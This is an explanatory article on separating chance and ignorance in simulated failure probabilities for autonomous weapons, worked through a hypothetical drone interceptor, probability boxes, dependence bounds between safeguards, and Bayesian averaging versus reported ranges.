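# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in simulation-based failure probabilities for autonomous weapons

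## What does a simulated failure rate leave uncertain?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack a target without further human decisions once a person has activated it. Examples include a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles and a small drone that hunts other drones. The exact scope of the term is disputed, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means.

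Armed forces are still moving towards such weapons. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the US military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the schedule for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

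Anyone deciding whether to field an autonomous weapon will want to know how often it fails. The usual measure is a failure probability, the chance that one engagement ends in a stated bad event. Here, an engagement runs from detecting an object to attacking it or holding off, and the bad event is an attack on an object that is not a valid target.

Engineers hope that an autonomous weapon will rarely fail, but a low failure rate is hard to measure. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. A thousand live trials of the real weapon on a range would then pass without a failure about nine times in ten, and engineers could not use that clean record to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one ten times lower. Trials also use up hardware and range time, and no range can reproduce every combination of dust, glare, birds and civilian aircraft that the weapon might meet. So engineers turn to a simulator,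 where an engagement uses only computing time.

### Monte Carlo estimation

The standard way to estimate a failure probability with a simulator is the Monte Carlo method, which simulates the engagement many times with new random conditions each time. For each run, the program draws the light, background clutter and viewing angle from probability distributions that engineers have chosen. It computes what the weapon's sensor would receive, passes that to the weapon's classification software and records whether a wrongful attack follows. If $k$ of $N$ runs end in failure, the estimate is $\hat p = k/N$.

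Each run behaves like the toss of a very lopsided coin that comes up "failure" with probability $p$. The outcome of one toss has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $N$ independent tosses has variance $p(1-p)/N$, and the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and $p$) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The true failure probability $p$ is unknown, so analysts calculate the standard error from the estimate $\hat p$. When $p$ is small, the relative standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of failures in $N$ runs. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures, and 100 failures give a relative standard error of about 10% however many runs it took to observe them.

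Here is how that works out for a simulator whose own failure rate is 2.3 in 10,000:

| Simulated engagements | Expected failures | Standard error | Error as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.00015 | 66% |
| 1 million | 233 | 0.000015 | 6.6% |
| 10 million | 2,326 | 0.0000048 | 2.1% |
| 1 billion | 232,600 | 0.00000048 | 0.2% |

Ten million runs estimate the simulator's failure rate to within a couple of per cent. That rate is the share of runs that would fail if this program ran for ever with these settings. The formula includes nothing about the real weapon. If the simulated dust is thinner than the dust over the battlefield, ten million runs give a very precise estimate for the wrong conditions.

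In a teaching example from FutureLearn, an online course provider, someone who does not know that dice have six faces builds a model die with five, numbered 1 to 5. Over many rolls, the model's average score settles at 3, while a fair real die averages 3.5. More rolls make the experimenter more confident in the average of 3 but cannot correct the error.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in the die example. Aleatory uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) is variation that more knowledge would not remove, such as the score from roll to roll, or the light and clutter from one engagement to the next. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) is ignorance that more data could reduce, about something with a definite value or form, such as the number of faces on the die.

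*Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), a report from the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia, gives industrial examples of both kinds of uncertainty. The weather on the day of an accident at a chemical plant is aleatory, because it is random as far as anyone can predict. The average permeability of a body of rock, which analysts need to model groundwater, is epistemic, because it has a single value that nobody will ever know exactly. "Reducible" uncertainty therefore cannot always be reduced to zero.

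*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) uses false alarms as a military example. Testing a detector can show how often it raises false alarms, but whether it will raise one on a given day remains a matter of chance.

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are usually mixed together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers describe its randomness with a distribution estimated from past records, and that estimate may be wrong. More records improve the distribution but do not make the wind less random. Li and colleagues describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. They warn that an analysis that blends the two will be biased and its results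 misread. Helton and colleagues also want analysts to keep them apart throughout the calculation, so that the final results still show them separately.

A Monte Carlo run as described above reproduces only chance variation. For everything else, it uses a single value the analyst chose.

### Where the ignorance sits

Epistemic uncertainty about a simulated weapon comes from model parameters, inputs, model form and solution approximation, the four sources listed in *Uncertainty Aggregation* (Mahadevan, 2018), a lecture by an engineer at Vanderbilt University.

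Unknown parameters are constants in the simulator whose values nobody has measured well. One example is how much signal the sensor loses at a given dust density. This quantity has a true value, which a laboratory with a dust chamber could estimate more accurately.

Inputs are the conditions that the simulator draws at random. Engineers have to estimate their distributions, and Mahadevan lists sparse data, imprecise data and measurement errors among the problems. If the engineers have weather records from one summer, they know only roughly how often dust will occur. Similarly limited records would give them a rough idea of how often a civilian aircraft will stray into the area. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) calls this case "mingled" because the variable is random and its distribution is only partly known.

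Model discrepancy is the difference between a simulator's output and reality that remains when the simulator's parameters are set as well as they can be. It arises from what the program leaves out or simplifies. For example, if a simulator treats dust as an even haze when real dust comes in sheets, no value of the dust constant will make the program right. Discrepancy is harder to estimate than a parameter because the list of omissions is open-ended. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* calls model uncertainty a fundamental problem of all computational models and "exceedingly difficult to quantify". Measuring discrepancy takes data from outside the simulator.

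Numerical error is the difference between the exact solution of the simulator's equations and the computer's approximation, caused for example by overly long time steps or too few simulated light rays. The Monte Carlo standard error arguably belongs here too. It is epistemic, even though it comes from random draws, because it describes ignorance of one fixed number, the simulator's own failure rate, and more computing can make it arbitrarily small. It is the only one of these errors that a table like the one above can show, and it is generally the easiest to reduce.

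### Does the label describe the world or the model?

The paper engineers most often cite on this distinction is *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009). It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The distinction therefore depends on the modeller rather than on nature, and the same quantity can carry either label.

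Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a given model. A coin toss is the usual example of pure chance, but they point out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face with better than even odds, so the uncertainty is epistemic in that person's model.

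Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic also depends on the purpose of the analysis. A planner estimating how a weapon will perform over five years of deployments can treat the dust on a particular evening as random, because nobody can measure it years in advance. For a commander about to launch, uncertainty about tonight's dust is epistemic, because the dust has a definite density that somebody could measure.

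The width of a reported range can depend on how the model is built as well as on how much is known. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, compares two models. One treats earthquakes as striking at random within a zone, and the other represents individual faults whose number, position and stress are all unknown. Because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty. But much more of the uncertainty in the fault model is epistemic, so the curves representing it are more widely spread. Similarly, a detailed weapons simulator with an explicit, unknown dust constant may give a wider range of failure probabilities than a crude one that lumps dust in with general scatter, even though the narrower range reflects no better knowledge.

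The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately ignorance. That is a real objection to ranges, but the distinction is still useful if the analyst states which quantities count as fixed unknowns and why. PNNL, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports a practical view from nuclear safety that the ambiguity does not matter if it does not affect what decision-makers can learn from a study. For a weapon, the question is whether each quantity takes a new value at every engagement or keeps the same value through all of them. Treating a constant quantity as random changes the answer considerably, as the example below shows.

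Machine-learning researchers have argued that two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to researchers using the two terms for several different things, including a measure of how scattered the data are and a forecast of how much additional data would help. This matters for weapons because a weapon's classifier is likely to be a neural network, and some methods make a network output separate estimates of the two uncertainties. Those estimates are a poor substitute for the analysts' own judgement about which uncertainty is which. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a test of twelve such methods by Mucsányi and colleagues. In every one, the two estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and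 0.999 (1 would mean identical order), so an image that scored as noisy tended to score as unfamiliar too.

### The interceptor example

A hypothetical case shows how much can depend on that distinction. A drone defends a site against hostile drones. When it meets some other object, its software computes a classification margin, a continuous measure of how far the engagement is from failing. If the margin falls below zero, the drone wrongly attacks the object.

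The margin varies by chance from one engagement to the next, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean, $\mu$, is fixed and depends on how much signal the sensor loses in dust. The engineers have poor data on that loss, so they can only justify saying that $\mu$ lies between 3 and 4. They have no grounds for calling 3.5 more likely than 3.1.

Structural engineers use the same arrangement for buildings and bridges. In the simplest case of Li and colleagues the margin is a structure's strength minus the load on it, failure is a margin below zero, and the failure probability becomes a function of the unknown parameters. For the interceptor that function is

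$$p(\mu) = \Phi(-\mu),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. At $\mu = 4$ the failure probability is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, one wrongful attack in about 31,600 engagements. At $\mu = 3$ it is $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, or one in about 740. The failure-probability range, meaning the lowest and highest failure probabilities compatible with what is known, runs from the one figure to the other, a factor of about 43.

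The failure probability varies this much, even though the mean is uncertain only by a third, because failures sit far out in the tail of the bell curve, where the curve drops steeply. For large $\mu$, the tail probability is close to the height of the curve at $\mu$ divided by $\mu$. Lowering $\mu$ from 4 to 3 multiplies the height by $e^{(16-9)/2} \approx 33$, and the division contributes another factor of 4/3, which makes about 44, close to the exact 42.6.

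The simulator's builders had to choose a value for the mean and used 3.5, which gives the failure rate of 2.3 in 10,000 shown in the table above. After ten million runs, they can report a 95% confidence interval from about $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. That interval covers only sampling error. The failure-probability range is about 70 times as wide, and another billion runs would not change it, but a dust-chamber experiment would. If the experiment showed that the mean lies between 3.4 and 3.6, the ratio between the top and bottom of the range would fall from 43 to about 2.

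Epistemic uncertainty can also make events depend on one another, an effect that a rate per engagement hides and that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider more important. Every drone of this type, on every mission in that dust, has the same unknown mean. Over 1,000 engagements, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 3% if the mean is 4 and about 74% if it is 3. If the dust loss were drawn afresh for each engagement, good draws would offset bad ones over a long campaign. Instead, all thousand engagements share the same value, whether good or bad.

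## How does a probability box keep chance and ignorance apart?

Finding the interceptor's failure-probability range took two calculations, one at each end of the interval for the mean. Engineers often want to know more about the margin than its failure probability, and they have to combine the margin with other uncertain quantities. A probability box, or p-box, lets them do both while keeping chance and ignorance separate.

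The starting point is the cumulative distribution function, the curve $F(x)$ that gives the probability that a quantity is at most $x$. It climbs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Engineers who do not know the curve exactly may still be able to draw one curve that it never falls below, $\underline F$, and one that it never rises above, $\overline F$. The p-box is that pair of curves, and it stands for every distribution function $F$ with

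$$\underline F(x) \le F(x) \le \overline F(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a Sandia report by Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), traces these bounds to work by Williamson and Downs in 1990. On a graph, $\overline F$ is the left edge of the box because the higher curve rises first.

### Reading the interceptor's box

Since the mean of the interceptor's margin lies between 3 and 4, the left edge of its box is the normal curve centred on 3, and the right edge is the one centred on 4:

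$$\overline F(x) = \Phi(x-3), \qquad \underline F(x) = \Phi(x-4).$$

The slant of the edges shows chance variation. Each edge rises from 2% to 98% over about four units of margin, because margins vary that much between engagements even when the mean is fixed. If the margin never varied, the edges would be vertical and the box would be a rectangle from 3 to 4. The horizontal distance between the edges shows ignorance. Here it is one unit at every height, because the engineers know the mean only to within one unit. The dust-chamber experiment would shrink this distance to 0.2 without changing the slant, and if the engineers knew the mean exactly, the edges would merge into a single curve.

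The failure-probability range is the height of the two edges at zero margin:

| Margin | Lowest probability of falling below it | Highest probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failure) | 0.000032 | 0.00135 | 43 |
| 1 | 0.00135 | 0.023 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The ratio between the two edges of the box is largest at zero margin. With a linear vertical scale, however, the box looks widest in the middle and both edges seem to lie on the axis at zero margin, so anyone interested in rare failures needs a logarithmic scale.

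The breadth of a probability box measures only how precise a prediction is, and a narrow box can still be inaccurate. In *Validation of imprecise probability models*, Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg treat accuracy, the match with observed data, as a separate question.

### Parametric boxes and free boxes

The interceptor's box is parametric, meaning the engineers know the distribution is normal and have intervals for its parameters. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017) contrasts this with a free box, in which the true distribution can have any shape that stays between the edges.

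The edges of a parametric box are the lowest and highest values that any allowed parameter setting gives at each point. They are easy to find with one unknown parameter. If the standard deviation were also uncertain, say between 0.9 and 1.1, each edge would consist of pieces of different normal curves. At zero margin, the worst case would be a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the best a mean of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The failure probability would then lie between $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-3}$, so the upper bound would be about 720 times the lower bound instead of 43 times.

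Treating the original box as free would not change the failure-probability range, because the two edges are possible distributions in both cases, but it would change what the engineers can learn from other data. Suppose they find that 2.14% of engagements are near misses, with a margin between 0 and 1. Under the normal family, only a mean of 3 fits this figure, so the failure probability must be at the top of its range. In the free box, the same figure is compatible with every failure probability in the range, because the shape of the curve above zero does not constrain its shape below zero.

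The difference also matters when the uncertain quantity is an input to the simulator. Suppose background brightness is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 3 and 4, and the classifier fails only when brightness is between 3.4 and 3.6. In the parametric case, a single mean applies to all engagements, and the failure probability is between 7% and 8%. In the free case, the distribution can concentrate on the failing values or avoid them, and the failure probability can be anywhere from 0 to 45%. Schöbi and Sudret describe how to compute this range. The analyst draws a random probability level, reads the interval of input values between the two edges of the box at that level, and searches the interval for the best and worst outcomes. Over many draws, the share that must fail gives the lower end of the range, and the share that could fail gives the upper end.

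The assumed shape of the distribution can matter more than its parameters. If the engineers trusted the mean and the standard deviation of 1 but had no reason to assume a normal distribution, they could use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Its one-sided form puts the failure probability at no more than $1/(1+3^2)$, or one in ten. Assuming a normal distribution lowers that bound by a factor of 74, but the reduction depends on the shape of the tail, where engineers have few observations or none.

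This is why the source of a box matters. Ferson and colleagues list five: assuming a distribution family, modelling the quantity in terms of simpler ones, applying Bayes's rule to a whole class of starting distributions, working from known constraints such as a range or a mean, and measuring. They say assumption is probably the easiest to make and the hardest to defend, and they warn that analysts overuse the central limit theorem (that sums of many small independent effects tend to a normal distribution) to justify assuming normality. They also cite psychological research on how badly people judge their own uncertainty. When people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth fell outside those ranges 20 to 45% of the time. If the interceptor's interval of 3 to 4 came from the engineers' judgement, it may well be too narrow, and the error would carry through to every number read off the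 box.

### Intervals, evidence and sets of distributions

Interval analysis is the simplest of several older and more general ideas closely related to the probability box. It computes with the lowest and highest values of each quantity and assigns no probabilities to the values in between. A box with vertical edges is an interval, and a box whose edges coincide is an ordinary probability distribution.

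A Dempster-Shafer structure is a probability distribution that puts its weight on intervals instead of points. It suits measurements known only to within a range. Suppose instruments record the margin in each of 100 engagements as a range, and one range lies wholly below zero, two straddle zero and 97 lie wholly above. The belief in failure is the share of the weight that must be failure, here 1%. The plausibility of failure is the share that could be, here 3%. Adding up the weights from left to right, once by the lower ends of the intervals and once by the upper ends, gives the two edges of a p-box.

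That conversion loses some information. For example, a structure with half its weight on the interval from 1 to 3 and half on 2 to 4 gives the same box as one with half on 1 to 4 and half on 2 to 3.

To convert a probability box into weighted intervals, an analyst cuts it into thin horizontal slices, each of which becomes an interval with a small weight. The 2003 report by Ferson and colleagues uses 100 slices of 1% as its standard, which is far too coarse for rare failures. The interceptor's lowest slice runs from a margin below zero to 1.67, so the calculated failure probability would be anything from 0 to 1%. Several of the report's examples also cut off the tails at the 0.5th percentile. Doing that to the interceptor's box would remove every margin below 0.42, and the weapon would appear never to fail.

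The most general of these ideas is a set of probability distributions, sometimes called a credal set. Analysts can put any distributions into the set, including collections that no pair of curves could specify. For example, the set of normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means from 3 to 4 is much smaller than the free box with the same edges. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The failure-probability range runs from the lower to the upper probability of failure.

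The statistician Peter Walley defined lower and upper probabilities through betting, without requiring that a true distribution exist. The lower probability of an event is the highest price someone would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens. The upper probability is the lowest price at which that person would sell the ticket, which equals one minus the lower probability of the event not happening. If a ticket pays \$10,000 when the interceptor's next engagement is a wrongful attack, an engineer who knew only the range would pay up to 32 cents for it and sell it for no less than \$13.50. The engineer would not trade between those prices, whereas a Bayesian who had averaged over the unknown mean would buy or sell at a single price.

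### Combining safeguards when the dependence is unknown

A weapon may have more than one safeguard. Suppose the interceptor also has a second sensor that can veto an attack, so that a wrongful attack happens only if the classifier and the veto both fail. Call the two failures $A$ and $B$, with probabilities $a$ and $b$. If they are independent, the probability of both is $ab$. If nobody knows how they are related, the mathematician Maurice Fréchet showed in 1935 that

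$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \ \le\ P(A \text{ and } B) \ \le\ \min(a, b).$$

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives a short proof of both bounds. The probability that at least one event happens, $a + b - P(A \text{ and } B)$, cannot exceed 1, so $P(A \text{ and } B)$ must be at least $a + b - 1$. The upper bound holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens.

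If two safeguards each fail once in 100 engagements and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10,000. Without assuming independence, the probability of joint failure can be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 100. It is 0 if the two never fail in the same engagement, and 1 in 100 if they always fail together, for example because thick dust defeats both.

Adding a safeguard lowers the upper bound on the probability of joint failure only if the new one fails less often than each of the others. A third safeguard with the same failure rate would reduce the probability under independence to one in a million, but the upper bound would still be 1 in 100. Two sensors operating in the same dust probably tend to fail together. An engineer who can rule out the opposite tendency may raise the lower bound to 1 in 10,000, but the upper bound stays at 1 in 100.

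The same rules work when the inputs are ranges. Suppose the second sensor has the same failure-probability range as the classifier. If their chance failures are independent in every state of the dust, the probability that both fail is at most $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. If nothing is known about the dependence, the upper bound is $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, the same as with one sensor. The case for adding the second sensor therefore depends almost entirely on evidence about when the two fail together.

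Dependence matters much less when either failure alone is enough to cause the bad event. If two events have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the probability that at least one happens lies between $\max(a,b)$ and $\min(1, a+b)$. For two faults with a 1% probability each, it is between 1% and 2%.

Ferson and colleagues work through an industrial example with both kinds of link, a pressure tank that may rupture while a pump is filling it. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if one relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with any of three other parts. If all failures are independent, the probability of a rupture is about $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ per use. If nothing is assumed about dependence, it lies between $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Nearly all the extra width comes from the pressure switch. If the switch fails independently of the other three parts, the combination is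 so rare that it adds almost nothing to the probability of a rupture, but if their failures share a cause, it could happen as often as the switch fails, once in 10,000 uses.

Ferson and colleagues conclude that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default and should justify any assumption of independence. Assuming independence by default makes calculations easier but can make a system look much safer than anyone has shown it to be.

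Analysts can also do arithmetic with whole boxes. To add two independent quantities, they cut each box into 100 intervals with a weight of 1% each. They then pair every interval from the first box with every interval from the second, and add the lower ends together and the upper ends together. For example, adding the interval from 11 to 15 to the one from 10 to 11.4 gives 21 to 26.4. Each of the 10,000 sums gets a weight of 1 in 10,000, and accumulating them produces the edges of the new box. Other algorithms bound the sum when the dependence between the quantities is unknown.

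### Tight bounds and repeated variables

Bounds are rigorous if they are certain to contain the truth whenever the inputs do. They are best possible if nobody could narrow them without more information. Fréchet's bounds are both. According to Ferson and colleagues, chaining such calculations also gives best possible bounds if no uncertain quantity appears twice and each step fully accounts for the dependence.

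Interval arithmetic can give too wide a range when the same unknown quantity appears twice in a calculation. If two interceptors fly in the same dust and their margins have the same unknown mean, between 3 and 4, the difference between their means is zero. Interval arithmetic that treats the two means as separate gives a range from −1 to 1, because it pairs the highest possible value of the mean with the lowest.

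The formula for at least one of two independent failures, $a + b - ab$, has the same problem. If $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0.2 and 0.6, evaluating it term by term gives a range from 0.04 to 1.16, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Rewriting it as $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ each appear once, gives the correct range, 0.36 to 0.84. When no such rewriting exists, analysts can split the input intervals into small pieces, compute the range for each combination of pieces and join the results. The joined range approaches the true one as the pieces get smaller.

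Repeating a random quantity in a calculation causes a different problem. The method of adding boxes described above assumes that the quantities are independent, and a quantity is not independent of itself. Adding a normal quantity with standard deviation 1 to itself gives a standard deviation of 2, but the method for independent quantities gives 1.41. The bounds may then be too narrow to contain the true answer, which is worse than being too wide.

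Finding the tightest bounds on a system is also NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that runs in a manageable time on every large case. Bounds that are rigorous but looser than necessary take little computation, which Ferson and colleagues put at about four calculations for each uncertain input.

A weapons simulator may use the same dust constant in thousands of places, so applying interval arithmetic line by line would give a uselessly wide answer. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the constant at one value, running the whole program, and repeating with other values. The constant is then the same everywhere within a run, and the lowest and highest results estimate the range of the failure probability. Sampling error aside, this estimate cannot be wider than the true range, but it can be narrower if the worst value of the constant lies between those tried.

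## Why not average over the unknowns and report one number?

Engineers can judge how likely each value of an unknown constant is, take the weighted average of the resulting failure probabilities, and report that one figure instead of the lowest and highest. Bayesian statisticians, who use probability to express how strongly a person believes something, favour averaging. Their critics reply that reporting the average implies knowledge that nobody has.

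### The case for one number

An essay in Scientific American illustrates the Bayesian view with a coin. Before the toss, people readily put the chance of heads at 50–50. If someone then tosses the coin, peeks at it and covers it up, most people hesitate but still answer 50–50, even though the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance. On this view, a probability can equally well express ignorance about the mean of the interceptor's margin.

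Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, argues that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability. A well-known argument for this uses betting. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it stays dry, is certain to lose 20 cents. Anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money in this way. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Bradley criticises this and other arguments for treating probability as the only adequate model of uncertainty. The betting argument is weak because it assumes that a person buys and sells at the same price. An engineer with a low buying price and a high selling price, as in Walley's scheme, breaks the rules of ordinary probability, but nobody can use those prices to force a sure loss.

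The practical argument for averaging is that a decision needs one number. If harm is proportional to the number of wrongful attacks, the expected harm over 1,000 engagements depends only on the average failure probability, not on the spread around it. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004), in *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They were responding to "challenge problems" from a 2002 workshop, which they considered unrepresentative of what experts can realistically supply. The same objection applies to the interceptor example, because engineers who know that the mean lies between 3 and 4 probably also know something about which values are more plausible.

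If the engineers give every mean between 3 and 4 equal weight, the average failure probability is

$$\bar p = \int_3^4 \Phi(-\mu)\,d\mu \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-4},$$

or one wrongful attack in about 2,700 engagements. This is higher than the $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ at the midpoint of 3.5, because the failure probability rises faster below the midpoint than it falls above it. Averaging therefore takes some account of the bad cases that a single best guess ignores.

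### Ignorance shared by a fleet

The chance of at least one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements runs from 3% to 74%, depending on the mean. A commander who hears only the average, $\bar p$, cannot see this range and might calculate the chance as $1-(1-\bar p)^{1000}$, which gives 31%. That calculation ignores that all the engagements share one mean. A Bayesian who works out the chance for each possible mean and then averages the results gets 27%, but that figure also leaves out the range.

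Lecture notes from APTS, a British training programme for PhD students in statistics, give the theorem behind the careful calculation, which Bruno de Finetti proved. It applies when a person regards the trials as interchangeable, so that their order carries no information. That person's probability of $k$ failures in $n$ trials must then have the form

$$P(W_n = k) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\, dF(q),$$

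where $W_n$ is the number of failures, $q$ is the unknown failure probability and $F$ is the person's distribution for it. The terms in $q$ and $1-q$ describe chance, and $F$ describes ignorance. Bayesian analysis therefore does keep the two apart, and the separation disappears only when the analyst reports the average of $q$ and discards $F$.

Discarding the epistemic uncertainty matters more as the fleet grows. If 100 drones fly 1,000 engagements each, the expected number of wrongful attacks is about 37.5. If each engagement had its own mean, the total would fall between 26 and 50 about 95% of the time. Since they share one mean, the expected total could be anywhere from 3 to 135. Under the engineers' flat distribution, the expected total has only about an 18% chance of falling between 26 and 50.

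The variance of the failure rate observed over $N$ engagements shows why a bigger fleet does not help:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N} + \left(1-\frac1N\right)\sigma_p^2.$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the unknown failure probability, which under the flat distribution is about $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$, almost as large as the average. The first term shrinks as engagements accumulate, but the second approaches $\sigma_p^2$. If a defence ministry bought fifty unrelated kinds of weapon, overestimates for some might offset underestimates for others, but fifty thousand copies of one drone, running the same software in the same dust, all share the same error.

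### A distribution over failure probabilities

Bayesians can avoid this loss by reporting the whole distribution of the failure probability, which is much more informative to a commander than the average. This is often called a second-order distribution because it is a probability distribution over a probability. For the interceptor, the flat distribution on the mean gives a 90% chance that the failure probability lies between $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, and a 9% chance that the weapon wrongly attacks in more than 1 in 1,000 engagements.

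These figures depend, however, on the choice to spread the weight evenly over the mean. The engineers could have spread it evenly over the failure probability instead, or over the number of engagements per failure. Each choice is "flat" in its own terms and covers exactly the same range:

| Quantity given a flat distribution | Average failure probability | Chance that it exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
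| Failure probability | 0.00069 | 27% |
| Mean of the margin | 0.00038 | 9% |
| Logarithm of the failure probability | 0.00035 | 8% |
| Engagements per failure | 0.00012 | 0.8% |

Engineers who know only the interval have no grounds for choosing among these rows. If they tried every possible distribution over the interval, the averages would fill the whole failure-probability range, so without choosing one, they are left with that range.

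A Bayesian would answer that the engineers should choose a distribution using what they know about dust and sensors, and that a range discards that knowledge. This criticism is fair when the knowledge exists. If the interval comes from repeated measurements, some values of the mean are better supported than others, and Bayes's rule can update the distribution as more measurements arrive. Bayesian methods can also calibrate a simulator against data, with a separate term for model discrepancy.

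When the distribution over the unknowns comes from expert judgement, its shape is partly the analyst's choice. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that experts usually state only a few features of their beliefs, such as some quantiles. Many distributions fit those statements, but analysts usually pick one from a convenient family and ignore the rest.

### A nozzle that passes or fails

The choice between a flat distribution and an interval can decide whether a design meets its requirement. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, simulated a nozzle that had to produce at least 2,600 newtons of thrust with 95% confidence. The supply pressure varied by chance. The effective exit radius could be anything from 16 to 20 millimetres, because the flow along the nozzle wall might be smooth, turbulent or a mixture, and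 there was no evidence favouring any value in that range.

Roy and Balch simulated a nozzle's thrust at 100 random pressures for each of 20 possible radii. The thrust that the nozzle would exceed with 95% probability ranged from 2,647.6 to 2,714.4 newtons, depending on the radius. When they treated the radius as uniformly random, they got 2,688.8 newtons. Since the real nozzle might have the worst radius, this was about 41 newtons more than they could assure with 95% probability.

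Both figures meet the requirement. Roy and Balch then subtracted about 82 newtons for numerical error and estimated model discrepancy, which lowered the assured thrust to 2,565.5 newtons, below the requirement. Subtracting the same allowance from the uniform result would leave about 2,607, a narrow pass. A hundred random pressures are probably too few to resolve a margin of 7 newtons, and the experimental data were synthetic. The study shows that the way an unknown is treated can change whether a system passes, but not how often that happens.

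Replacing an interval with a distribution can matter far more for rare failures. Roy and Balch also consider the sum of a chance quantity, uniform between 0 and 1, and a fixed unknown quantity in the same interval. Suppose failure means a sum below 0.1. If the unknown is 0, the failure probability is 10%. An analyst who treats the unknown as uniformly random gets 0.5%, a twentieth of the worst case, because both quantities must then happen to be small.

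### False confidence in satellite collisions

Replacing a flat distribution with a better one may not solve the problem. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that any probability distribution that represents ignorance can mislead, even when it comes from data. Their example is two satellites passing close to each other. Because tracking data contain errors, operators place a bell-shaped distribution over the unknown distance between the satellites at closest approach, then calculate the probability that this distance is smaller than the satellites' combined radius, $R$.

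Suppose the tracking data point to a direct hit, with a standard deviation $S$ in each direction. The calculated collision probability is

$$1-e^{-R^2/2S^2}.$$

If $S$ is ten times $R$, the calculated collision probability is at most 0.5%, whatever the estimated distance. Operators will therefore always calculate at least a 99.5% chance that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Worse tracking lowers the calculated risk further, an effect that aerospace researchers call probability dilution.

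Dilution would be correct if the uncertainty were aleatory. If a faulty thruster pushed one of the satellites in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. The mathematics is the same for poor tracking data, but poor data do not change where the satellite goes.

Operators know that they should respond to small probabilities. Balch and colleagues report that a NASA team treats a collision probability above $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ as high risk. They calculate that this threshold catches about 91% of impending collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined radius, and 65% when it is twenty times. Above about 34 times, it catches none, because even data pointing to a direct hit give a probability below the threshold. For satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres, this limit is 170 metres, and uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres.

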